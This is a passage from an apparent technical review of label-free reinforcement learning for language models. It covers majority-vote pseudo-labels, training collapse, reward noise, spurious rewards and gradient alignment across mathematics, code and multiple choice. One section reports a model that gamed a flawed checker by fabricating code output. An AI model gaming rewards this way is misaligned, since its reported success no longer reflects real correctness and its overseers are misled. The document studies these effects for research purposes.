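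A penalty for moving away from the base model could discourage a constant answer, but at the usual strength it has little effect. Suppose the base model ends in 1 once in a thousand responses to some problem. Always ending in 1 then requires a divergence of at least log 1,000, or 6.9. Shafayat and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.007, while raising agreement from 50 to 100 per cent adds 0.5 to the average reward. In experiments by He and colleagues, a penalty five times as strong delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

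Classical self-training has the same degenerate solution, which is why the expansion theorem without pseudo-labels sets a minimum size for every class. Arazo and colleagues instead added a penalty to the training objective. For *C* classes, let $\bar h_c$ be the average probability that the network gives to class *c* over all images. The penalty is

$$R_A=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac1C\,\log\frac{1/C}{\bar h_c}$$

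With ten classes, it is zero if all classes are equally common in the predictions. It rises to 1.85 if one class has 91 per cent of the average probability and the others have 1 per cent each.

The objective in their experiments also contained the entropy penalty of Grandvalet and Bengio. With 500 labels and a strong entropy penalty, a weak class penalty left an error of 84.0 per cent, close to the 90 per cent error of a network that puts every image in one class. Making the class penalty 20 times as strong reduced the error to 23.4 per cent. Both runs used mixup and the 16 labelled images per batch, so these weren't enough by themselves to keep the error low.

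The rule works because the classes in CIFAR-10 are known to be equally common. For mathematics problems, nobody knows in advance how often each number should be the answer.

### Wrong votes on new problems

In the runs that collapsed, both label accuracy and single-sample accuracy fell. If a large training run were just many copies of the process in the convergence theorem, label accuracy would stay the same, because every problem would keep its first majority answer.

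He and colleagues tracked reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose reward matches the gold reward. Hardening alone can lower it. When the majority answer is wrong but the wrong answers are scattered, most of them still get the correct reward. Once all rollouts for a problem give the same wrong answer, all their rewards are wrong. Reward accuracy then equals the share of problems whose majority answer is correct. For the mathematics model that Zuo and colleagues trained on AIME 2024, hardening could have lowered reward accuracy from 92 per cent to between 20 and 50 per cent.

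The observed falls are much larger. He and colleagues trained seven models from three families on DAPO, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, until reward accuracy dropped below 1 per cent, which took 14 to 195 steps. Hardening could cause this only if fewer than 1 per cent of the original majority answers were right, which is implausible for the stronger models.

The timing is even harder to reconcile with the simple account. At 32 problems per step, 195 steps cover only 6,240 of DAPO's 17,398 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, so their model passed its peak after at most 9,600. The models were therefore voting for wrong answers on problems they had never trained on. Training cannot entrench an answer to a problem the model has not yet seen, so the damage must have come from training on other problems.

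The assumption that a problem's majority answer never changes is the one that fails. He et al. defend it by arguing that every update makes the leading answer more probable, so it keeps its lead. This holds for updates from the same problem, but their experiment did not test the effect of updates from other problems, because they trained on four problems one at a time.

In a real run, all problems share the model's parameters. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that this sharing causes majority voting to collapse, so that the model gives the same answer to every problem. When an answer wins the vote on one problem, the update makes its tokens more likely, and some of that change carries over to other problems. The answer then wins more often on those problems too, which leads to more updates in its favour.

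A small model shows when this feedback takes hold. Suppose a single shared parameter multiplies the odds of the answer 1 on every problem, and the vote always finds the most probable answer. On a hard problem, 1 has a probability of 10 per cent and 30 other answers have 3 per cent each. On an easy problem, the correct answer has 90 per cent and 1 has 1 per cent. If *p* is the probability of the answer 1 and *w* that of a different winning answer, the expected reward pushes the parameter by

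$$p\,(1-p)\ \text{ if 1 wins},\qquad -\,p\,w\ \text{ if the other answer wins}$$

A hard problem pushes it up by 0.09 and an easy one pushes it down by 0.009, because the model rarely answers 1 on easy problems and training has few such answers to discourage. One hard problem therefore balances ten easy ones, and the model starts to answer 1 more often if more than one problem in 11 is hard.

As 1 becomes more common on easy problems, they push back harder. If half the problems are hard, the spread stops when 1 has reached 78 per cent on hard problems and 25 per cent on easy ones, where the correct answer still wins. If three quarters are hard, the push from easy problems is never strong enough. The answer 1 overtakes the correct answer there as well, and from then on every problem favours it. (A real network has many shared parameters, and the easy problems also strengthen their own correct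 answers, so the exact proportions mean little.)

This fits the finding that difficult data cause earlier collapse. In the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, accuracy fell within the first pass over DAPO, but only after more than two passes over the easier MATH training set. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy didn't fall in three passes. It also fits the comparison of seven models by He and colleagues, in which the models that collapsed later also gained more from training with gold rewards. A model that can solve more of the problems has fewer on which an arbitrary answer can win.

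### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, and *Don't Peek at the Answer* concludes that majority voting inevitably leads to one shared answer. Their case is strong for long training on large, difficult sets. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same decline on DAPO with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model eight times the size of the one He and colleagues used in most experiments. Larger models may even be less stable, since Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable earlier than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

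The claim is too general. A model that gives each problem its own fixed answer produces only unanimous groups, which provide no reward signal. On a small set of problems, training can stop in this state before a shared answer has spread. Shafayat and colleagues saw this on AIME 2024, where the model ended up giving nearly every problem its own fixed answer but stayed accurate. On the easiest third of DAPO, agreement quickly rose to about 90 per cent, which left little to learn from. The researchers accept that more training might still lead to collapse there.

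Some models also remained stable on the full DAPO set. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, kept its reward accuracy above 80 per cent throughout its run, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200. This shows that the starting model can matter more than any training setting that He and colleagues tried, although one run doesn't rule out the distilled model ever collapsing.

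A training set of 512 problems is not a general limit either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports TTRL runs on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with 32 problems per step and 40 passes, or about 625 steps. The runs by He and colleagues on 512 DAPO problems were almost the same size and length, and they always collapsed. On MATH-500, all five models improved by 5 to 17 points. The MATH-500 runs used instruction-tuned models and half the learning rate, but the most obvious difference is that MATH-500 is much easier.

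Across the six benchmarks in that paper, three of the 30 TTRL runs collapsed. Two were on AIME 2025, with the only models that started below 1 per cent accuracy on that set. The third was with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

The count of three may be too low. On the same MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent or so that a model would score by choosing the same letter every time, but the paper doesn't mark this run as a collapse.

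## Errors that cancel across prompts and errors that add up

All prompts share one set of parameters, so a wrong label on one problem can damage the answers to others. Sharing can also make wrong labels harmless, if they push the parameters in different directions and cancel out. Which happens depends on what the errors have in common. Learning theorists first studied this question for wrong labels in classification.

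### Random and systematic wrong labels

In 1988 Angluin and Laird analysed what Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, calls the simplest type of label noise. A source flips each training label with probability *ε*, whatever the example looks like. A classifier with true error *e* then disagrees with the noisy labels on a share

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,e$$

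of examples. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, a classifier with a true error of 5 per cent disagrees with 32 per cent of them, and one with an error of 15 per cent disagrees with 36 per cent. The better classifier still looks better, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so the learner needs about six times as many examples to detect it. At *ε* = ½ every classifier disagrees half the time. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* points out that no amount of computation helps then, because every label is the result of a coin toss.

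The flip rates can also differ between classes, as long as they add up to less than one. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) generalises a 2013 theorem by Natarajan and colleagues. A learner that knows both rates can adjust its loss function to learn the same classifier from noisy data as it would from clean data.

More data does not correct systematic errors. If the 30 per cent of labels that are wrong all fall on one recognisable kind of example, a classifier that copies the errors agrees with every label, while the correct classifier disagrees with 30 per cent of them. Adding data then only makes the wrong classifier look more certain to be right.

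Self-training theory usually assumes the worse case, in which errors add up. A classifier computes its pseudo-labels from the inputs, so its errors follow a pattern that the next classifier can learn. The expansion theorem therefore allows for any pattern of errors up to a certain size. Co-training needs independent views so that one learner's mistakes look random to the other.

When a majority vote is wrong, the error is predictable, since a second vote on the same problem would usually give the same answer. But the wrong answers to a thousand different problems may share no pattern, so a model would have to memorize each one. It can't do that in one pass, so the errors may act like noise.

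### Noise in the reward

In reinforcement learning the errors are in the reward. Let $r^*$ be a rollout's correct reward, $\rho_+$ the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho_-$ the probability that it rejects a right one. The average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=\rho_+ +(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\rho_+$. Random errors therefore multiply the expected update by $J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-$. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. The model learns more slowly if $J$ is positive and gets worse if it is negative.

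*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment it describes, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, close to the 75.9 per cent it reached without noise. The low starting accuracy suggests that much of this gain came from learning to present answers properly. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on only 30 per cent of questions were reversed, although the formula predicts slower learning.

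The noise in such experiments can also be less harmful than the errors of a majority vote. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) draws new noise each time a prompt appears, so an error on one pass may be gone on the next. A model that misunderstands a problem tends to make the same error again.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of random and systematic checker errors in full training runs on arithmetic, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. The researchers then made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its responses with it, mostly reasoned correctly, and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the output, and accuracy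 fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent in a clean run. Collapse was possible even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because training made the rewarded behaviour more common. Majority voting has the same weakness, because it rewards a model that always gives the same answer. A low error rate at the start of label-free training is therefore little guarantee of a low one at the end.

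### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues apply this reasoning to the difference between two updates. Both use the same rollouts, but one takes its rewards from majority votes and the other from reference answers. The two differ only on prompts where the vote is wrong. Summed over a batch, the majority-vote update splits into two parts:

$$G_{\mathrm{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\mathrm{gold}}+E_\perp$$

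The vector $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the gold update. Shrinkage, *β*, is the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the update based on votes. A positive value below 1 acts like a lower learning rate. Misdirection, $R_\perp$, is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of the gold update. It measures how far the votes push the model in a direction that gold rewards would not.

Misdirection depends on how the errors of different prompts add up. For *B* vectors with typical length *s* and average pairwise alignment *ρ*,

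$$\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Bigr\|^2=B\,s^2\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The squared length of the sum of *B* vectors contains *B* squared lengths and *B*(*B* − 1) dot products of different vectors. If the dot products average zero, the sum's length grows in proportion to $\sqrt B$, as in a random walk. If the vectors share even a slight common direction, the dot products eventually outweigh the squared lengths, and the sum's length grows in proportion to *B*.

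Now let a share *ε* of the prompts have a wrong vote. Write $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ for the length and alignment of the perpendicular errors, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ for those of the gold gradients. Dividing one sum by the other gives

$$R_\perp^2=\frac{\varepsilon\,s_e^2\,\bigl(1-\rho_e+\varepsilon B\rho_e\bigr)}{s_g^2\,\bigl(1-\rho_g+B\rho_g\bigr)}$$

Misdirection therefore shrinks toward zero as the batch grows if the errors have no direction in common ($\rho_e=0$). For example, if 30 per cent of the votes are wrong, errors and gold gradients are equally long, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, misdirection is 0.22 with 256 prompts and 0.12 with 1,024. If the errors were as aligned with one another as the gold gradients are ($\rho_e=0.02$), misdirection would be 0.35 with 256 prompts and would never fall below 0.30.

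Wilson and colleagues correctly describe misdirection as vanishing for any error rate, but this does not mean that training works at any error rate. Wrong votes can also push directly against the gold update, which counts as shrinkage. Random flips of the gold reward give *β* = 2*ε*, so if more than half are flipped, the model moves opposite to the gold update, even when a large batch cancels the perpendicular errors.

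### Gradients from five models

To measure alignment, the researchers computed a gradient for every rollout and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. They could then calculate the update any reward would have produced from the same rollouts.

Even two gold updates from different prompts aren't parallel, because most of a prompt's gradient is specific to that prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gold updates from two halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.371, and majority-vote updates from the two halves had a cosine of 0.352. A majority-vote update from one half and a gold update from the other had a cosine of 0.360. Dividing 0.360 by $\sqrt{0.371\times0.352}$ corrects for the limited number of prompts and gives a cosine of about 1 between the majority-vote and gold updates.

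| Model | Gold and gold | Vote and gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

Estimates above 1 result from sampling error. The result is precise for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but much less precise for the Llama models, whose intervals extend down to 0.921, which would mean an angle of 23 degrees.

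In Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 on prompts where the majority answer was correct. The alignment between errors from the votes was 0.0004 or less, about the same as with a random reward. In the three models with estimates, the shared part of the gold signal outweighs the prompt-specific part once a batch has more than 37 to 66 prompts.

A prompt's own label also has little influence on how the model's output for that prompt changes. In the two Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 0.4 per cent of the change in its output. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, but the full majority-vote update still raised the expected gold reward on 82 per cent of them, because right votes on other prompts outweighed each prompt's own wrong vote.

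This explains a result that the theory of single prompts could not. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer changed from wrong to right on 13 of 66 hard MATH-500 problems, nearly three times the rate that resampling alone would produce. None of these problems was knowingly included in the training set.

### What the shared direction might contain

The comparisons leave out prompts on which every rollout was wrong, because the gold update is zero there. A majority vote still produces an update on those prompts, always towards a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included these prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine barely changed, at 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The lengths they report imply that the update also went about 36 per cent further in the gold direction.

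That extra progress can't come from rewarding right answers, since these prompts had none. Formatting is a likely source. In the first step of the gold run, only 67 per cent of responses had an answer that the grading program could read, and an unreadable response gets no reward under either scheme. Training on even a wrong vote therefore teaches the model to finish its solution and state an answer. Wilson and colleagues compared many rewards but did not include one given for any readable answer, so it is unclear how much of the agreement between votes and gold rewards concerns mathematics rather than formatting.

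### Random flips and flips by length

The clearest evidence that the structure of reward errors matters comes from a control experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The researchers flipped a fixed share of the gold rewards, either at random or by choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones.

| Rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
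| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

At an error rate of 20 per cent, random flips leave the direction of the update intact, but flips by length nearly destroy it. At 30 per cent, flips by length would move the model away from the gold direction. Length may be an unusually damaging rule because the researchers sum each gradient over all the tokens in a response, which tends to give long responses more weight.

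The damage depends on which direction the errors share as well as how closely they align. A reward model (a network trained to score responses) had errors that were more aligned with each other than the length rule's, at 0.054 against 0.043, but its corrected cosine with gold was still 0.982. Errors that point partly along the gold direction mostly change the size of the step rather than its direction.

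Confidence rewards did worse than votes because they favour the same kind of response on every prompt. With response length held constant, Intuitor's cosine with gold was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. This fits the earlier finding that Intuitor hardly improved a Llama model that gold rewards did improve.

### From one step to a whole run

Agreement at each step doesn't guarantee that two runs produce the same final model. Wilson and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, for 26 steps of 256 prompts. On one set of 256 prompts, the cosine between the two updates rose from 0.898 before training to 0.972 after 20 steps. Wrong votes among the prompts they could compare rose from 41 to 81 over the same period, so the updates became more alike as more labels were wrong.

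Over steps 3 to 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the gold gradients. The accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594. The exponent would have been 0.540 if the same errors had pointed in random directions, so the errors added up slightly faster than a random walk.

A cosine of 0.030 is small, but by the formula for sums its effect starts to dominate after about 1/0.030, or 33, steps. If the cosine stayed constant, the gap between the runs would then grow in proportion to training, at roughly a tenth of the distance that gold training covers. It may well change, because the errors acquire a common direction when one answer starts to win on many unrelated problems, as happened in the models that collapsed in longer runs. The measurements stop after 20 steps of 256 prompts, or 5,120 prompts, which is about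 where problems might begin, since the run of Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 prompts. Wilson and colleagues also report that the entropy of their vote-trained model rose sharply after step 15, but they don't analyse that phase.

Gold rewards were already ahead by step 20. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority-vote training and to 0.845 with gold rewards. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 points with gold rewards. Majority-vote training therefore achieved about 90 per cent of the gold-reward gain in single-sample accuracy but only a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy, which is mostly what sharpening would produce. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts didn't close the gap in a test at step 10, so misdirection within single steps is probably not the cause.

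The source of the labels also mattered. At step 20, the untrained model's votes were right on 33 per cent of prompts and the current model's on 35 per cent, but the untrained model's votes delivered only 63 per cent of the gold update, compared with 98 per cent for the current model's. This favours refreshing the labels, although in other experiments fixed labels made long runs more stable.

### Gains when almost every vote is wrong

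He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base got better at other problems after training on 32 problems with wrong majority answers, and even after training on a single problem whose pseudo-label was usually wrong. They selected the 32 problems using 64 rollouts each but trained with votes among eight rollouts, so one or two votes were right in a few early steps.

Cancellation can't explain these results, although they look like strong support for it. A batch of one has no other prompts whose errors could cancel its own, and 32 prompts are too few for the shared gold signal to take over. The same 32 wrong answers also recurred at every step, so their errors could easily add up. Most importantly, there were almost no right votes to provide a signal even if the errors had cancelled.

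The improvement must come from something that even a wrong label rewards, such as finishing the solution, presenting the answer properly or using a method the model already handles well. So it matters how much a model can gain from rewards that contain no information about correctness.

### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, put this to the test (the lead author is not the Shao who introduced GRPO). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards for 300 steps. Its accuracy on MATH-500, initially 49.4 per cent, rose by the following amounts:

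| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model itself had produced | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The 27.1-point gain from majority voting looks much less impressive given that random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points. However, spurious rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models.

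The researchers trace much of the effect to the model's tendency to write Python code while solving a problem, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of the model's responses included such code, and 60.9 per cent of those were correct, against 28.0 per cent of the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to 90 per cent or more. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4 per cent. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training, and many published gains look smaller by that standard.

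A random reward has an expected advantage of zero, so it shouldn't move the model in any consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains they saw from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which typically stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has grown by a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.9 can't reach it because the limit would be above 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards gave no consistent gain.

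That explanation is still disputed. Gupta and Joshi cite an objection that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping does make the model more deterministic, but that lower entropy alone doesn't improve it. Random rewards can also work on models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that they brought some runs to high accuracy starting from mid-training checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model.

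The 24.1-point gain from training on wrong answers came partly from labels that were actually correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the labels and found that 16.4 per cent were correct, because a problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed these and trained the same model on only the wrong labels. On MATH-500, it scored 9.0 points below a model trained on clean labels and no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

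Wilson and colleagues' account predicts this for a batch without right labels, where no signal about correctness remains. Zhu and Kang found a loss of about 3 points on MATH-500 with half the labels wrong, a third of the loss with all of them wrong. Right labels can evidently outweigh many wrong ones, although the wrong ones still lower the score.

Spurious gains can't explain the gradient measurements. Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients at a point where clipping has no effect, and found that the gradient from a random reward had no consistent direction in any model, while the gradient from the majority vote had the gold direction. The accuracy gains could still be spurious, because they trained only Qwen models.

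### Answers the model may have seen before

Contamination is a simpler explanation for some of these gains. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models received the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and had to reconstruct the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B succeeded on 54.6 per cent of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

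*Reasoning or Memorization?* generates new arithmetic problems of any length to avoid testing models on problems they may have memorized. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on the new problems. Shao and colleagues saw something similar on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Gold rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

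Wilson and colleagues checked MATH-500 against their training problems and found one exact copy and 22 close matches. This check can't show what Qwen3-4B-Base saw in pretraining, so for some of the 13 problems where the majority answer became correct, the model may just be recalling memorized answers better.

Contamination doesn't explain the results on Llama, where gains are small with any reward. Majority voting raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 52.7 to 58.5 per cent on MATH-500, and gold rewards raised it to 59.0, according to figures that Wilson and colleagues read off plots by Shafayat and colleagues. In another comparison, averaged over MATH-500 and GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 56.2 to 59.1 per cent with majority voting and to 60.4 with gold rewards. In both cases, majority voting achieved most of the gain from gold rewards, and as far as anyone knows, memorised test problems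 didn't contribute.

### Many fresh prompts or a few old ones

Wilson et al. advise drawing fresh, diverse prompts so that errors don't accumulate. He et al. found the opposite pattern, in which training was stable on small training sets and collapsed on large ones.

Both can be right, because training on a small set soon stops by itself, once the rollouts for each problem agree. The errors on those problems accumulate, as Wilson and colleagues would expect, but have little time to spread to other problems. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree, so the updates continue, along with any error they share.

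Fresh prompts make each step more accurate, while the length of training determines how far a small shared error can move the model. In that comparison, He et al. used batches of 32 problems for 600 steps. The batches were too small for errors to cancel well, and the runs were long enough for a small shared error to matter. Wilson et al. used batches large enough for good cancellation, and their 26 steps were too few for a small shared error to matter. Training for 600 steps with several hundred fresh problems per step would show whether large batches prevent collapse or only delay it.

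## How the conditions fare in mathematics, code, science and open questions

Most evidence on label-free training comes from mathematics, where short final answers make voting easy. Wilson and colleagues measured how errors align on mathematics problems only, and they expect self-generated labels to do worst where many people share a misconception. Four conditions matter in other subjects: the initial majority answer should usually be right, errors on different prompts shouldn't push the model in the same direction, a second view should make different mistakes, and a program should be able to tell whether two answers match.

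The table applies these conditions to six kinds of task, mainly for small open models. Verdicts marked M are based on measurement, and those marked A are based on argument.

| Task | First majority mostly right? | Errors unshared across prompts? | Independent second view? | Answers match exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes on MATH; on AIME it depends on the model (M) | Yes early in training, no in long runs on hard sets (M) | Partly: rewordings and other models repeat many errors (M) | Mostly: answers are usually numbers (A) |
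| Code | Doubtful: a small model solves about one problem in seven (A) | No under confidence rewards, which shorten all responses (M) | Yes, where tests exist (A) | No: equivalent programs can look different (A) |
| Science with worked answers | Depends on pretraining (A) | No in one long run, which ended in 0 everywhere (M) | Partly: units expose some errors (A) | Partly: units, rounding and formulas vary (A) |
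| Multiple choice | Depends on the subject (M) | Doubtful: one letter can win on many questions (A) | Weak: models choose the same wrong option (M) | Yes, but often by chance (A) |
| Popular misconceptions | No, by definition (A) | Doubtful: fame may mislead on many questions (A) | Weak: models learn from similar texts (A) | Yes, for short answers (A) |
| Essays and advice | Undefined until someone decides what counts as the same answer (A) | Probably not: a judge may favour one style everywhere (A) | Weak: ten judges are worth about 3.5 (M) | No (A) |

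### Mathematics

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 answers to each of 128 MATH problems and did the same for AIME. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on 3.9 to 25.8 per cent of the MATH problems and 3.9 to 75.8 per cent of the AIME problems. Whether voting suits a set of problems therefore depends on the model.

When the most common answer was wrong, it made up 65 to 87 per cent of all wrong answers on MATH and 20 to 63 per cent on AIME. Errors in general are less concentrated than this, because a wrong answer has to be common to win the vote. On MATH, the easier set, most wrong votes therefore occur because the model strongly favours one wrong answer. More rollouts or a vote-share threshold are unlikely to remove these errors.

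Different models also make the same mistakes. On 53 per cent of the MATH problems that several models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. Coincidence can't explain this when the answer could be any number. A panel of models can still be useful if their errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that voting across models can select solutions better than process reward models, which are networks trained to score each step, and that the deciding factor is low correlation between the models' errors.

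### Science and graph puzzles

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compares Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, on science, and on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. For each model, the researchers kept only problems that it solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. This filter uses the true answers, so even the runs with self-generated rewards used some information from labels.

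With 1,024 training problems, majority voting improved only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in both mathematics and science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Zuo and colleagues had improved Llama models with majority voting, but on a smaller set of problems, where training is usually more stable. Rewarding self-certainty eventually caused collapse in every setting.

Qwen2.5-3B improved at science, then collapsed after about 500 steps. This was the run in which the model ended up reasoning soundly and then answering 0. Science answers can be written in several ways, which may have contributed. A correct result can appear as "68.4 g", "68.4 grams" or "0.0684 kg", and these split the vote unless the grading program treats them as equal. If 40 per cent of the rollouts reach the right answer but are divided equally among four ways of writing it, each gets 10 per cent and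 loses to a 0 with 15 per cent.

The researchers also tested wrong labels by replacing the true answer, on a chosen share of problems, with the model's own most common wrong answer from 96 attempts. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of labels wrong. Llama models in both subjects, and Qwen on graph puzzles, deteriorated once half the labels were wrong. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every error rate, which suggests that the model was memorising the labels.

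Wilson and colleagues found that errors cancelled about as well in Llama as in Qwen, though with wide margins of error. They measured only the untrained Llama model. The wrong-label experiment repeated the same 2,048 problems with the same wrong labels, which gave the errors time to accumulate.

### Code

Majority voting is hard to apply to code because two programs can do the same thing without sharing a line. Comparing their outputs would solve this but requires running the programs. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore tested only confidence rewards. (This is not the Jin who studied causal direction.) Three of these rewards, self-certainty, entropy and average log-probability, are also used in mathematics. The fourth, probability disparity, is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the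 response.

In one experiment, researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems. For comparison, they trained another copy with ground-truth rewards from test cases.

Confidence rewards worked well at first. Accuracy reached 16.6 per cent at step 30 with the entropy reward, compared with 15.4 per cent at step 100 with gold rewards. But accuracy then levelled off or declined under all four confidence rewards, and had fallen to 9.3 per cent under self-certainty by step 200. Average response length under the confidence rewards also fell, from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with 5,300 under gold rewards.

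Part of the early gain may come from the limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Responses averaged 7,300 tokens, so many must have run out of space, and shorter ones would score better even if the reasoning hadn't improved. With the limit doubled for testing, the model trained on gold rewards scored 17.9 per cent at step 80, compared with 14.0 per cent for the one trained on self-certainty. By step 105, self-certainty training had also made the model more confident in both right and wrong programs, so its confidence distinguished them less well than after gold training.

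Jin and colleagues then tried confidence training as a warm-up, followed by 40 steps with gold rewards. The self-certainty model from step 50 reached 15.1 per cent accuracy, about the same as with gold rewards alone, but the one from step 105 reached only 12.0 per cent. Their conclusion that gold rewards can't repair a late checkpoint is too general, because the same treatment brought accuracy to 14.8 per cent after 105 steps with the entropy reward and to 14.2 per cent after probability disparity.

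Training directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems delayed the decline, as small sets did in mathematics. The choice of starting model gave less protection than in mathematics, where the same model stayed stable under majority voting in a run by He and colleagues. Because both the subject and the reward differed, comparing the two experiments can't show which difference caused the collapse.

### Multiple-choice questions

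With a fixed list of options, checking whether two answers match is trivial, but a match is weaker evidence of correct reasoning. Suppose half the rollouts reason correctly and the rest guess at random among four options. An eighth of all rollouts then guess right, so a fifth of those with the right answer only guessed it, and the vote rewards them too. If the answer could be any number, hardly any guesses would be right.

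Fixed options also limit how far errors can scatter. If the correct answer has probability *u* and there are *m* options, the wrong ones share 1 − *u*, so at least one of them has a probability of $(1-u)/(m-1)$ or more. The correct answer can lead only if

$$u>\frac{1-u}{m-1},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad u>\frac1m$$

With four options, an answer needs more than 25 per cent of the votes to win, but in some of the MATH-500 problems that He and colleagues tracked, the winning answer had under 10 per cent.

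A preference for one letter is an obvious candidate for a shared error, because the same letter can be the top answer to unrelated questions. In the simple model of a spreading answer, a letter with a probability of 30 per cent pushes the shared parameter by 0.21, more than twice as much as a number with a probability of 10 per cent. The resulting collapse would also be harder to notice, because a model that always chooses A still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

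Other models are a weak check on a model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The paper attributes the vote's shortfall to correlated errors, but including weaker models would also lower the vote's accuracy below that of the best model.

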